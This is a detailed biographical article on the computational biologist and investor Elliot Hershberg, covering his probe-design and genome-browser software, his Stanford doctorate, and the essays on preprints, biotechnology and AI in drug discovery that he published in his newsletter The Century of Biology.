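# Elliot Hershberg: career as a genomics researcher, founder of The Century of Biology and biotech investor

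## Training in biology and computing, and the research software he built

Elliot Hershberg is a computational biologist, writer and venture capital investor in the San Francisco Bay Area. He has a PhD in genetics from Stanford University and writes a biotechnology newsletter called The Century of Biology. He is also a partner at Amplify Partners, an early-stage investment firm, where he helps lead the biology fund, according to his newsletter's About page. Before becoming an investor, he worked in laboratories and on software teams, and he is first author on the papers for two research tools from those years. PaintSHOP designs the fluorescent probes that biologists use to find genes under a microscope, and JBrowseR gives R programmers an interactive map of a genome.

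Both tools belong to genomics, the study of whole genomes (the complete DNA of an organism), mostly by sequencing and computation. Computational biology is the broader field that uses software, statistics and machine learning to answer biological questions. Researchers in these fields often post a paper online as a preprint before peer review, and the main preprint server for biology is bioRxiv. Hershberg, Close and colleagues described PaintSHOP in a bioRxiv preprint, *PaintSHOP enables the interactive design of transcriptome- and genome-scale oligonucleotide FISH experiments*, on 6 July 2020. Hershberg, Camplisson and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version under the same title in the journal Nature Methods in August 2021.

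A few terms help explain Hershberg's work as an investor. A venture capital fund pools outside investors' money to buy stakes in young private companies. A seed round is a company's first substantial investment, usually made before it has a product or revenue. Amplify's biology fund invests at about that stage. *Amplify Bio Manifesto* (Hershberg, 2025) announced $200 million for technical founders, meaning scientists or engineers who start a company based on their own expertise. A platform company is a biotech company built on a technology meant to yield many products instead of one drug. One example is Infinitopes, an Oxford spin-out that Amplify backs. *Infinitopes* (Hershberg, 2026) describes the company's method for finding vaccine targets in tumours, which it hopes will lead to a series of cancer vaccines.

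His career in outline:

- **2016:** summer research on the spread of cancer at Southwestern University in Texas
- **2018:** BA in biology, with a minor in data science, from Southwestern
- **2020:** BS in computer science from Oregon State University; PaintSHOP preprint, from the University of Washington (July)
- **2021:** JBrowseR paper, from the University of California, Berkeley (July); PaintSHOP in Nature Methods (August); start of the Stanford doctorate
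- **2022:** fellowship at the investment firm 8VC; start as Biotech Partner at Not Boring Capital
- **2023:** JBrowse 2 paper (April)
- **2025:** end of the doctorate; partner at Amplify, which announces its biology fund in May

The years for his doctorate and his start at Not Boring come from an unsigned profile on a networking site, *Elliot Hershberg*, and are less reliable than the rest. 8VC's fellowship page, *Elliot Hershberg*, is a more reliable source for part of that period and lists him in the 2022 cohort as a Stanford PhD student.

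### From the bench to computing

The earliest dated record of Hershberg in a laboratory is a 2016 news item from his college, Southwestern University, titled *Students Investigate Possible Factors of Endometrial and Breast Cancer Progression*. It describes a summer project in which he and another student, Sid Pradeep, worked with the biologist Maria Todd on metastasis, the spread of a cancer to other organs. They studied tight junctions, one of the structures that hold cells together, because a tumour cell has to detach from its neighbours before it can travel through the blood.

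They planned to compare cancerous and normal cells from the breast and the lining of the uterus, looking for overproduction of three junction proteins: claudin-3, claudin-4 and occludin. Where the cancer cells overproduced one, they would suppress it with small interfering RNA, short strands that pair with a gene's messenger RNA and lead the cell to destroy it. Then they would measure how the cells moved and invaded in a dish. Hershberg told the university that the summer's goal was to control the dose so that they could turn a junction gene down by different amounts, "playing with one gene (at a time) and seeing what happens". The item dates from early July, when the work was still under way, and includes no results.

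His other early research was in Seattle, his home city. In his profile on Amplify's site, he recalls returning every summer to work at the University of Washington's Cancer Vaccine Institute. (Either "every summer" is loose or he split 2016 between the two places.) Choosing a target is much of the difficulty in designing a cancer vaccine. A flu vaccine can target viral proteins, which healthy human cells do not make. A tumour grows out of the patient's own cells and shares most of their proteins, so a vaccine with a badly chosen target would make the immune system attack healthy tissue. Hershberg explained this problem in the Infinitopes post and said he had "cut [his] teeth" on it.

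How much he contributed is harder to establish. He wrote in his 8VC profile that he had helped design cancer vaccines. SynBioBeta's *Elliot Hershberg*, a speaker biography for a 2025 biotechnology conference, has nearly the same wording, so he is probably the source of both. Neither names a vaccine, a target or a publication.

He dates his turn to computing to 2015. He writes on the Amplify page that he read "a set of research papers" that year that changed the course of his life by persuading him that early computational tools could speed up the development of new medicines. He does not name the papers or give details that identify them. The change took longer than his account suggests, since he was still at the bench a year later, silencing junction genes with Todd. He earned a biology BA with a data science minor in 2018 and a second bachelor's degree, in computer science, in 2020.

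By the summer of 2020, he was a research scientist and engineer in the Department of Genome Sciences at the University of Washington, a job that required both biology and computing. He worked with Brian Beliveau, a specialist in imaging the genome, and developed PaintSHOP as part of the job.

### PaintSHOP

Fluorescence in situ hybridization, or FISH, shows where a piece of DNA or RNA sits inside a cell. The base A pairs with T and C pairs with G, so a single strand of DNA sticks to any strand with the matching sequence. To locate a gene, a researcher orders short synthetic strands, called oligonucleotides or oligos, that match parts of it. The researcher adds a fluorescent label to them and applies them to chemically fixed cells. Under the microscope, a bright spot marks where these probes have stuck.

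One oligo is usually too faint to see, so a probe set covers the target with many. Hershberg and colleagues recommend more than 20 probes across more than 400 letters of RNA, and more than 200 probes across more than 10,000 letters of DNA.

A probe can also bind to the wrong site, because genomes are full of repeats and near-copies. A probe of 30 to 37 letters (the length the PaintSHOP team chose for its new collections) can bind to a site that matches only most of its sequence, and that site then glows too. Scattered off-target binding raises the background until the real spot is hard to pick out. If many probes from a set bind at the same wrong site, the result can look like a second copy of the gene. A designer therefore wants to know how likely each candidate probe is to bind at each imperfect match in the genome.

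A program called NUPACK uses the thermodynamics of base pairing to calculate the probability that two given strands will form a duplex, a paired double strand, under given conditions. But it is far too slow to evaluate candidate probes for a whole genome. Beliveau's earlier design program, OligoMiner, instead used a classifier, a model that sorts probes into classes. This was fast, but it did not produce a score for ranking acceptable probes.

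PaintSHOP has a regression model in place of the classifier, and the model predicts the NUPACK probability itself. The pipeline first collects candidates with a suitable length and melting temperature. An alignment program, Bowtie2, then searches the genome for up to 100 places that each candidate matches wholly or in part. For every such pairing the model takes in a few numbers that are cheap to compute:

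- the lengths of the strands
- their GC content (the share of letters that are G or C, which bind more tightly)
- the counts of each two-letter combination
- Bowtie2's score for how well the pair lines up

The model is an XGBoost regressor, selected by an automated search over more than 100 candidate models and data transformations. XGBoost builds a series of small decision trees, each a short chain of yes-or-no questions about the input numbers, and each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. The data consisted of 406,814 pairs of probe and target site from the OligoMiner work. The laboratory had made the target sites in software by shortening probe sequences and inserting or changing letters, and had run NUPACK on every pair. The team set aside a quarter of the pairs (101,704) for testing. On these the model reached an R² of 0.974, where 1 means perfect agreement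 and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Its root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical miss, was 0.0657 on a probability scale from 0 to 1.

The model agrees closely with NUPACK's predictions, but this comparison doesn't test it against microscope observations. The test pairs come from the same artificial collection as the training pairs, and wherever NUPACK predicts binding inside a real nucleus incorrectly, the model trained to imitate it will too.

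The team made over 140 million predictions in less than a day on a computing cluster, while direct simulation with a similar number of jobs would have taken more than about 32 days. At that pace, running NUPACK just once for each probe now in the database would take roughly two months, and a probe can have up to 100 sites to check.

To turn the predictions into something a biologist can use, Hershberg and colleagues add up the probabilities at all *n* wrong sites and multiply by 100:

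$$\text{off-target score} = 100 \times \sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i$$

For example, a hypothetical probe might have three wrong sites in the genome, with predicted binding probabilities of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30. These sum to 0.42, which gives a score of 42. Read literally, this means the probe would occupy 0.42 wrong sites on average. The third site contributes most of the score, and a neighbouring probe with only the first two would score 12. The model's typical error at one site is worth nearly 7 points, so scores of 42 and 45 are about equally good. The score also doesn't show how the binding is spread across sites. Forty-two sites at 0.01 each would score 42 too, but under the microscope they would appear as a faint haze instead of one possible false signal. The pipeline also counts how often the most common 18-letter stretch of a probe occurs in the genome, which should catch highly repetitive probes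 whose matches exceed the limit of 100.

The resulting database holds over 298 million probes for nine organisms: human, mouse, rat, chicken, zebrafish, fruit fly, the worm *C. elegans*, baker's yeast and the plant *Arabidopsis*. Four of its 16 genome-scale collections came from earlier published work. The team argued that getting from such a collection to an order form had required considerable skill in bioinformatics. In the PaintSHOP web application, a user enters gene identifiers or chromosome coordinates and gets the matching probes within seconds. The user can then set a maximum off-target score, or ask for the same number of probes on every target, in which case the program relaxes the limits only for targets that fall short. Finally, the user adds the extra sequences the experiment needs (primers for copying the probes, barcodes for telling targets apart) and downloads a file ready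 for a DNA supplier.

To test the whole process, the team designed probes for 30 regions spread along the human X chromosome, with exactly 1,000 probes for each. Every region had its own barcode, so they could assign it any of three colours. In one experiment they coloured the chromosome in three solid blocks of ten regions, and in another they repeated the three colours in turn from end to end. Both patterns appeared on real chromosomes as programmed. This is good evidence that the software turns a design into working probes, but weaker evidence for the off-target score, because the cut-off was a permissive 100 (the probe in the illustration would have passed easily) and the experiment did not compare low-scoring probes with high-scoring ones.

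Hershberg shares first authorship with Conor Camplisson. According to the statement of author contributions, Hershberg, Camplisson and Beliveau conceived the study and wrote the manuscript, and the three wrote and optimized the code with Ryan Chern. Hershberg was also one of six people who worked out the features of the web application, but not one of the four who did the validation experiments. On the preprint a year earlier, he was the sole first author and Camplisson was third. *Single Copy Oligonucleotide Fluorescence In Situ Hybridization Probe Design Platforms*, a 2021 review of such tools, notes that PaintSHOP adopts OligoMiner's procedure for finding candidate probes and improves parts of it.

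Other laboratories quickly adopted the tool. In October 2021, two months after the journal paper, Houchins and Kruithoff (2021) posted a step-by-step protocol for designing probes with it. Arcadia Science (2022), a research company, built two code notebooks around the PaintSHOP pipeline so that researchers could run it on genomes beyond the nine organisms in the database. A 2024 zebrafish study, *Transcription bodies regulate gene expression by sequestering CDK9*, used the tool as its makers intended. To see where certain genes sat relative to clusters of transcription machinery in the nucleus, the researchers downloaded the ready-made zebrafish probe collection, chose genes at least 40,000 letters long and covered by at least 400 probes, and thinned the probes to about ten per thousand letters. They then joined each probe to their own primers and readout sequences.

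### JBrowseR and JBrowse 2

Hershberg next moved to the University of California, Berkeley, and joined the bioengineer Ian Holmes's team, which develops the genome browser JBrowse. A genome browser lets users pan and zoom along a chromosome much as they would on an online map. The sequence runs from left to right along a ruler of coordinates, and each track below it shows one kind of data, such as genes, variants, or the sequencing reads used to identify those variants. Because the tracks share the same coordinates, a geneticist can see which gene a suspicious mutation falls in and whether the reads support it.

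The team had rewritten JBrowse from scratch as JBrowse 2, using web programming tools that many biologists have never used. A large share of bioinformaticians work in R instead. In *JBrowseR*, Hershberg, Stevens and colleagues (2021) presented a package of R functions that lets R users set up the browser without writing web code. They can open it from the R console, inside an R Markdown document (a file that mixes text, code and results), or inside a Shiny app, an interactive web page written in R. Hershberg already knew Shiny from the PaintSHOP web application, which also runs on it.

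Earlier R packages could exchange messages with a genome browser but could not embed one in a document or app. JBrowseR can, and it also lets users compute a result in R and pass the table straight to the browser as a new track. A Shiny app can also receive information from the browser. One demonstration app collects the regions a user bookmarks into a table for further analysis, and another loads the SARS-CoV-2 genome. Hershberg and colleagues write that the package considerably lowers the expertise needed to put a genome database on the web. This is plausible, though they support it with these demonstrations rather than a user trial.

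Hershberg is the first of eight authors on that paper and the fifth of twenty on the main one, published in April 2023. In *JBrowse 2*, Diesh, Stevens and colleagues (2023) explain that the old browser was designed to show a single genome, which made it a poor fit for comparing species and studying structural variation, two tasks that cheap sequencing had made common. To compare species, the new browser can stack the grape genome above the peach genome and draw lines between the related stretches. Structural variation means large deletions, duplications and swaps between chromosomes, which are frequent in cancer. A user can click on a suspected break and see both sides at once, with the individual reads that cross from one to the other.

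Hershberg is first author of the paper on JBrowseR, one of the seven products that Diesh and colleagues list under the JBrowse 2 name. He is also second author on another, JBrowse Jupyter, which does a similar job for people who work in Python. He is fifth of twenty authors on the JBrowse 2 paper, but that position doesn't show which parts of the software he wrote.

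## The Stanford doctorate and the founding of The Century of Biology

Hershberg could have started his doctorate in the year he spent on the JBrowse team. In February 2020 he flew from Seattle to interview at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a genetics institute on Long Island that also ran bioRxiv. He recalls the visit in *CSHL*, a 2026 essay in The Century of Biology. The visit lasted three days and included eleven faculty interviews, two to three times as many as at most graduate programmes. He found it "wonderful and intense" but went to Stanford instead, and he doesn't explain why.

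Because of the pandemic, Hershberg faced an entirely virtual first year of graduate school, and a tweet from Ian Holmes had drawn his attention to JBrowse. He deferred the doctorate for a year, as he recounts in *A Summer Hiatus*, a 2024 post in The Century of Biology, and worked remotely as a software engineer. He started the newsletter during that year, a few months before he began the doctorate.

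### The doctorate

He took August 2021 off from the newsletter to begin graduate school, which supports the starting year on the unsigned networking profile. According to his 8VC profile, in 2022 he worked in the Montgomery Lab in Stanford's Department of Genetics, where he combined human genetics with "multi-omics" to study what genetic variants do in health and disease. A variant is a place where people's DNA differs. Comparing many people's genomes can show that carriers of a variant get a disease more often, but not why. Multi-omics adds measurements of several kinds of molecule, such as RNA and proteins. If carriers also make unusually little of one protein, for example, researchers can test whether that shortage contributes to the disease. The profile describes this aim but no results.

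By 2023 his adviser was Michael Fischbach, a Stanford bioengineer known for research on the microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body. Hershberg thanked Fischbach as his adviser in a newsletter post that year, and the Fischbach Group's *People* page lists Hershberg as a graduate student. *Introducing Amplify Bio's new advisors* (Hershberg and Dhaliwal, 2026) also mentions the relationship and announces that Fischbach will advise Amplify too.

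There is much less evidence of what he did in Fischbach's group. The networking profile has one line, "Tools for Mining Proteins, Genomes, and bioRxiv Preprints", dated 2021 to 2025. The capital letters suggest it may be a thesis title, but it appears only in that profile. Hershberg's *About* page and Amplify's page both list the Stanford PhD without naming a thesis. One piece of protein software from those years, the Interactive Mutation Browser, is well documented, but he built it for a course and called it a side project.

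He also credits graduate school with turning him towards investing. On Amplify's page, he writes that being in Silicon Valley showed him how startups could put research on computation and biology to practical use.

### A journal club by email

Hershberg started the newsletter partly to replace the departmental seminars and journal clubs, regular meetings where researchers discuss a new paper, that he had lost while working from home. He also couldn't find an outlet that covered the science he cared about most, so he decided to write up one new bioRxiv preprint every Sunday.

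The first post, *Ejecting molecules from nanopores* (Hershberg, 2021), appeared on 28 March 2021 and covered targeted nanopore sequencing. A nanopore sequencer reads a strand of DNA as it passes through a tiny pore, and the targeted version can eject an unwanted strand to free the pore for a more useful one. The topic was fairly technical, and the newsletter's original About page shows that Hershberg was writing for fellow specialists. His daily alerts contained more interesting papers than he could read, and he wanted to help others with the same problem. He promised an emphasis on genetics, genomics and bioinformatics.

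The name echoes a prediction by the geneticists Craig Venter and Daniel Cohen, dated Paris, autumn 2004. They wrote that after a century of physics "the 21st century will be the century of biology", with genome research taking the role that combustion, electricity and nuclear power had held. Hershberg put the quotation at the top of his later About pages. His own argument is that cheap computing produced the internet, and the cost of reading DNA has fallen faster than the cost of computing power did under Moore's Law.

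He had hoped for 100 weekly readers within a year and reached that number in 24 hours. Keeping to the Sunday schedule was harder. The newsletter's 2021 sitemap lists 17 posts before the August break, close to one a week, but only nine between his return and the end of the year, while he was a first-year doctoral student.

The Century of Biology began to cover a wider range of subjects in 2022. Nearly every title its sitemap lists for early that year refers to a method or a finding, such as "Automated genome assembly". Hershberg then published a five-part series, "What's different?", on sequencing, DNA synthesis, scale and software, followed by a profile of the company Ginkgo Bioworks and an essay on the purpose of biotechnology. By June he had written over 60,000 words, as he noted in *Meet the editor* (2022).

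In *The COB Vision*, Hershberg restated the newsletter's purpose, mostly describing what he already did. He published it in early May 2023 (the first readers' comments date from 7 May), when he had more than 10,000 readers and had written about 100,000 words. He wrote that his essays came in "three flavors". Some explained new science, usually from a preprint, and he grouped his own software prototypes with these. Others analysed companies and business strategy. The rest discussed why anyone should pursue biotechnology. He also said he wanted the newsletter to stay free, and he had by then run advertisements from at least one sponsor, Cromatic, a startup that helps biotech companies outsource laboratory work.

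### Preprints and the missing reviewers

Hershberg gave two reasons in *The COB Vision* for writing about preprints. The first is that journals can take months or years to publish important work. His own PaintSHOP paper appeared in Nature Methods thirteen months after the preprint. The second is that if he wrote only about papers in Cell, Nature and Science, their editors would already have decided what mattered, while choosing from bioRxiv forces him to develop "good scientific taste" himself.

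He had argued more broadly for preprints in *On preprints* (2022), ranking them among the most promising new technologies in the life sciences, alongside gene editing and DNA sequencing. Much of the essay is history. Drawing on an article by Saloni Dattani, he points out that compulsory peer review is more recent than most people assume. Nature published the structure of DNA before it required peer review. It introduced the requirement only in the 1970s, after its editor learned that American researchers suspected the journal of favouring British authors.

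He then describes the economics, which he admits are hard to explain to outsiders. Scientists submit papers for free, other scientists review them for free, the authors pay thousands of dollars to publish, and universities pay again to read the result. The system survives because scientists' careers depend on it. He reports that 70% of faculty candidates at major research institutions had a first-author paper in Cell, Nature or Science. Scientists can avoid the delay by posting a preprint, and still submit the same paper to a journal. bioRxiv checks that a manuscript meets basic requirements and often posts it within 24 hours. Hershberg expected the century's breakthroughs to appear first on preprint servers, and the prestige of the big journals to fade as a result.

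The history weakens the idea that science can't work without formal review, but it doesn't show that review is useless now. Biologists who opposed preprints had a reasonable worry, because a physicist can often check a colleague's derivation at a desk, while a biological result may depend on months of messy laboratory work that a reader can't inspect.

Readers don't reliably check preprints after they are posted, either. In a 2025 opinion piece in The Scholarly Kitchen, a journal founder compares preprints to blog posts that look like reviewed articles, and cites a 2020 study in which only 7% of preprints on bioRxiv and its medical sister site, medRxiv, had received any comments. The founder has an interest in defending peer review, and the 7% leaves out criticism by email, on social media or in lab meetings. Even so, the figure is low if open discussion is meant to replace referees.

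On the original About page, Hershberg told readers not to expect peer review or "harsh critiques" from him, because he wanted to highlight work that excited him. That was candid, and it is a sensible policy for a journal club of specialists who can judge a paper for themselves, but it suits a general audience of 10,000 less well. Non-specialists who read about a preprint in The Century of Biology get no referee's objections and few of Hershberg's own. The only filter is his taste for exciting results, and surprising results are often the ones that most need checking.

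### The Interactive Mutation Browser

He also published software through the newsletter. The main example is the Interactive Mutation Browser, which he built for a Stanford course on foundation models (large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks) and presented there in *Interactive Mutation Browser* (2023).

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. A mutation that changes the chain can disrupt that shape and stop the protein from working. ESM, a model from Meta, learned statistical patterns from a huge number of protein sequences, much as a chatbot's model does from text, and can predict a protein's shape from its sequence in seconds. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had already used ESM to predict the effect of every possible swap of one amino acid for another in human proteins.

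Nobody can do the same for combinations of changes. A chain of 400 amino acids allows 7,600 single swaps (19 alternatives at each of 400 positions), about 29 million double swaps and about 73 billion triple swaps, before counting insertions and deletions. Hershberg wanted to let a biologist pick one combination and look at it. The user pastes in a sequence and edits it, and a track along the top records each change. When the user clicks a button, the app sends the original and edited sequences to Meta's public server, which returns a predicted structure for each. The browser displays the two structures side by side in 3D, with the altered parts in red.

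Hershberg acknowledged the app's limits. The server refused sequences longer than 400 amino acids, which excludes many human proteins. He suspected that overlaying the two structures would work better than showing them side by side. The app also didn't display how confident ESM was in each prediction. This seems the most serious problem, because a user who sees a loop move can't tell whether the mutation is the likely cause or the prediction is unreliable there. The post doesn't include a test on mutations with known effects. Hershberg fairly described the tool as a prototype for exploring what such models can and can't do.

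He published the browser in a newsletter because academic science gives little credit for software. A new tool usually earns its makers a short paper called an application note, which he considered worth "peanuts" compared with a full article. The last time he had written one (probably for JBrowseR, though he doesn't name it), it failed the basic screening at bioRxiv, a server he keenly supported, on the grounds that a useful software package isn't a research result. He released the browser's code openly and offered to discuss co-authorship with anyone who helped turn it into a paper.

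### Why pursue biotechnology

Hershberg answers this question most fully in *Viriditas* (2022), named after a Latin word for greenness. He argues that pursuing biotechnology is "a moral and aesthetic imperative". In June 2022, he had told readers that he was holding back an essay because he felt strongly about its ideas. He very likely meant *Viriditas*, which was his next post, in mid-July.

Hershberg wrote it partly in response to technologists' views of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, regarded AGI as the most important technical problem in the world. Several engineers Hershberg had met felt that their own projects were pointless if AGI was going to solve everything.

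He begins his reply by saying that he wants life, meaning cells, forests and babies, to flourish in the universe. Many technologists believe in substrate independence, the view that a mind could run equally well on silicon or on neurons, and some look forward to filling the world with digital minds. Hershberg instead states a "substrate preference" for carbon, which he acknowledges is aesthetic.

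Hershberg also argues that cells are the only working nanotechnology anyone knows of. They arrange matter with atomic precision, which human engineers can't do from scratch, but engineers can adapt what evolution has made, as they did with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He concludes that anyone who wants more life in the universe should work on biotechnology. He expects material benefits as well, because people could grow enough food, medicine and building materials to end scarcity.

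A reader identified the argument's weak point in a comment on 17 July 2022, asking whether there were any reasons to prefer biological life that weren't "aesthetic and axiomatic" and adding that benevolent AGI or digital minds could also end scarcity. If so, the material benefits support biotechnology without making it an imperative, and the case for biological life depends on a preference that Hershberg himself calls an axiom. Another commenter quoted the philosopher Nick Land on the mass death through which natural selection works, which complicates the essay's claim that evolved life is beautiful. The argument is stronger as a reply to those discouraged engineers. Someone who already shares Hershberg's preference wouldn't consider a universe full of digital minds a success, so AGI alone doesn't make biology pointless for them.

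Ten months later, in *The COB Vision*, he listed three kinds of "doom and gloom": that political progress is hopeless, that climate change will kill everyone, and that AI will turn people into "gray goo". (The term comes from an old worry that self-copying nanomachines would consume everything around them.) He responded with his conviction that a beautiful future for living things is possible "if we steer in the right direction". Many people who worry about AI would agree with that condition but disagree with him about how hard the steering is. He doesn't discuss that question or any specific risk from AI, so the passage is more a statement of his outlook than an answer to the pessimists. He described *Viriditas* as a first step towards a fuller philosophy.

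### The pause of June 2024

By June 2024, Hershberg counted more than 200,000 words written for the newsletter and nearly 20,000 readers. On 23 June, he announced in *A Summer Hiatus* that he would stop writing for the summer to finish his PhD thesis, which he called the last chapter of his research career. He then planned to expand the newsletter and put it on a "sustainable foundation" that would give him time for more and better essays. The newsletter's archive shows that he returned on 22 September with an essay on Living Carbon, a company that engineers trees. He published one more essay in October and the next on 16 February 2025.

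## The newsletter's essays on AI and biotech companies

In October 2024, Hershberg wrote about the drug company Nimbus Therapeutics. On 16 February 2025, he published a study of another drug company, BridgeBio, which was attempting what he called "Moneyball for biotech". Both essays belong to a series on hub-and-spoke companies, in which a parent firm sets up a separate subsidiary for each drug. They were very different from his Sunday preprint notes of 2021.

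He was also publishing far less often. He published 27 posts in 2021 and 29 in 2022, but only ten in 2024 and five in 2025. The posts got longer over the same period. Those up to June 2022 averaged about 1,400 words, and his recent essays are often three or four times that length.

In January 2026 Hershberg published "Going Founder Mode On Cancer", about the medical care of Sid Sijbrandij, a co-founder of the software company GitLab. In April he published a post whose web address ends in "eroom", presumably a reference to Eroom's Law, the observation that new drugs have become steadily more expensive to develop. His report on a symposium about AI in biology followed in June. Searches turned up no later posts, though he may have published some.

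Hershberg had written about AI from the start, usually about models for one task. In May 2024, *Generating (Somewhat) New Biology with AI* was still about protein language models, the kind behind his mutation browser. Over the next two years, his essays addressed larger questions about the drug business, whole cells and the work of scientists.

### When a type of medicine becomes easy to copy

In *On Modality Commoditization* (March 2025), Hershberg asks who makes money once many companies can produce the same modality, or type of medicine. He begins with the entrepreneur Bob Duggan, who sold an American startup to the drug company AbbVie for $21 billion in 2015. A decade later, Duggan had a new drug, licensed from a Chinese company, that had beaten Keytruda, Merck's $30-billion-a-year cancer treatment, in a clinical trial. Merck then bought a drug of the same type as Duggan's from another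 Chinese company for $500 million.

To explain how this became possible, Hershberg goes back to the first biologics, which are medicines made by living cells. Few people could engineer them when Genentech started in 1976. Today a drug company can order a new antibody from many suppliers. He sorts antibody companies into three generations and finds that their value drops about tenfold with each one. Amgen is worth $168 billion and Regeneron $78 billion. Adimab, which discovers antibodies for other companies, is worth perhaps $5–10 billion, and newer suppliers such as FairJourney Biologics are worth about $1 billion or less.

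The tenfold pattern is weaker than it looks. Amgen and Regeneron own and sell drugs, while Adimab and FairJourney sell a service to drug makers, which explains part of the gap. The newer firms have also had less time to grow, and Hershberg extrapolated Adimab's value from a share sale ten years earlier. Even without the pattern, the long list of suppliers is good evidence that antibody discovery has become a commodity.

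Hershberg then turns to "fast followers", companies that make a better drug against a target someone else has already proved. He cites a 2003 analysis of drugs launched between 1991 and 2000, which found that most blockbusters aimed at known targets and that followers created more value than the riskier pioneers. Investors crowded into this strategy. Many of their startups hired contract research organizations (CROs) to do all their laboratory work, and many of the leading CROs were Chinese. After China reformed its drug policies in 2015, companies there could start trials quickly and at low cost. They began to develop their own drugs against the same targets, which leaves American fast followers with little advantage.

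Hershberg then considers whether AI will change this. In the pessimistic case, antibody discovery is already mostly solved, AI adds little, and the AI companies join the many small suppliers. In the optimistic case, a user describes the ideal drug and a model designs it. His evidence for the optimistic case comes from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington. In March 2024 the lab posted AI designs for nanobodies, which are miniature antibodies, but these bound their targets too weakly to be drugs. Within a year it had extended the method to another antibody format and used a laboratory technique to make the binding much tighter. Hershberg admits that he is extrapolating from two data points.

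Even then, the models could become commodities. DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts molecular structures, in May 2024. By September the startup Chai Discovery had released a strong open competitor, and a group at MIT released another about two months later. Hershberg therefore expects knowledge of disease to become more valuable as molecules become less so. He points out that the GLP-1 drugs for obesity grew out of an insight into biology and didn't depend on a new modality. He also expects companies to find protections other than patents. For example, an algorithm designs each dose of a personalized cancer vaccine, so the company with the most patient data might make the best vaccine and attract still more patients.

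One reader of The Century of Biology granted the optimistic case for AI-designed antibodies but asked how much they would help. The reader suspected that scientists understand only a small minority of more than 10,000 diseases well enough to know what a perfect antibody should bind. In Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, scientists have apparently identified the cause, yet the drugs have failed or achieved little. This is a serious objection to the hopes for such antibodies, but a weaker one to the main thesis, because Hershberg expects scarce knowledge of disease to become valuable. His thesis is harder to defend against another reader's point that a company selling such knowledge has to prove it, which can take years of clinical trials, while a chip designer can usually check a simulation within months.

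In the trade press article *Blazing new paths for biotech*, Finrow and Klowden (2026) call the argument convincing and add that AI has made it "trivially easy" to design around a rival's patent. They suggest that companies keep a new target secret for as long as possible, combine drugs against known targets, or build a manufacturing method that rivals can't readily copy. Their example of the last approach is Lumen Bioscience, and the article discloses that Finrow runs the company.

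### Simulating a cell

Drug targets would be easier to choose if researchers could test an idea on a simulated cell first. In *What Are Virtual Cells?* (June 2025), Hershberg compares two ways of building one. Scientists can write down the cell's rules by hand or have a neural network learn them from data.

His example of the first is the work of Markus Covert at Stanford, who set out in 2008 to simulate *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with one of the smallest known genomes. Covert and two graduate students spent two years scanning nearly a thousand papers for data. The team divided the cell into 28 processes and assumed they don't affect one another within a single second. The program could run each process separately for one second, pass results between them, and repeat. The model they published in 2012 included every annotated gene and matched a wide range of metabolic measurements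 to within a factor of ten. By 2021 a similar model of *E. coli* covered 43% of the bacterium's roughly 4,000 genes. Human cells are far more complicated, and Hershberg writes that it may be "a leap of faith" to think anyone can model them this way.

A group of AI researchers and biologists proposed the alternative in *How to Build the Virtual Cell with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which grew out of a workshop at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organization. Their virtual cell would work in three steps:

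1. A model converts measurements of a cell into a "universal representation", a long list of numbers that places similar cells close together.
2. A "manipulator" alters the numbers in the way a drug or a genetic change would alter the cell.
3. A "decoder" converts the result into something a biologist can interpret, such as a microscope image or a table of gene activity.

Hershberg takes the plan to model the cell seriously mainly because of the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods with enough computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. This happened in language, where neural networks overtook decades of hand-built linguistic models. Cheap sequencing now produces so much cell data that the same might be possible in biology. The drawback he sees is that, if the plan works, biologists will have a model of the cell that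 they don't understand and will have to study by experiment.

He gives plenty of room to the evidence against the early models. In September 2024, German biostatisticians tested several on a specific task, predicting how a cell's gene activity changes when researchers turn up two genes at once. They compared the models with a formula that simply adds the two separate effects:

$$\Delta_{AB} = \Delta_A + \Delta_B$$

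Each Δ is the change in another gene's activity on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that turning up gene A doubles that activity (+1 on a base-2 scale) and turning up gene B raises it by about 40% (+0.5). For turning up both, the formula predicts +1.5, or about 2.8 times the normal level. Because it only adds the two effects, it can't represent any interaction between A and B, which is the main thing an AI model is supposed to contribute here, but it still had lower errors than the AI models. Eric Kernfeld found much the same across a broader range of datasets in his thesis work at Johns Hopkins.

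Hershberg's answer was a new model called State, which the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, released the week he published. State accounts for noise in the measurements, appeared to do better than the simple formulas, and improved with more data, as the Bitter Lesson predicts. But the evidence came from its developers, and one of the key datasets came from Tahoe, a company in which, as Hershberg notes, Amplify had invested. Five months later he reported that entrants in Arc's public contest for such models had learned that somewhat arbitrary changes to their data could push them to the top of the leaderboard, so a high score was poor evidence of a good model.

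Some biologists are more sceptical. In *Virtual cells*, Srivatsan of the Fred Hutch Cancer Center writes that the catchy name has so far been more successful than any result. Most of these models learn from RNA, and in GEN's *Virtual Cells Go Multiscale to Predict Complex Biology*, Arc's Hani Goodarzi points out that "a cell is not only its RNA". He doesn't consider this fatal, because language models became powerful on text alone, which is also an incomplete record of human communication. Hershberg concludes that the first success will be persuading biologists to run a query or two before they start an experiment.

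### Selling AI tools to drug makers

Biotech investors have usually preferred companies that make drugs to companies that sell tools. Schrödinger has sold drug-discovery software for 35 years and is worth about $1.5 billion, while a single drug programme that Nimbus developed with Schrödinger's technology sold for more than $4 billion. In *On AI Infrastructure in Biology* (November 2025), Hershberg asks whether AI could make selling tools a large business too. He describes three ways this might happen and ends each with a ten-year prediction containing two blanks, X and Y, for readers to fill in.

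| Story | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Computing becomes a standard research supply | Billions of dollars spent on AI computing in biology | New startups' share of that spending, in per cent |
| Computers replace laboratory experiments | Percentage of experiments in the R&D market that are computational | Percentage of those experiments that new startups run |
| AI guides decisions about drugs | Millions of dollars spent per drug programme on AI tools for critical decisions | New startups' share of that spending, in per cent |

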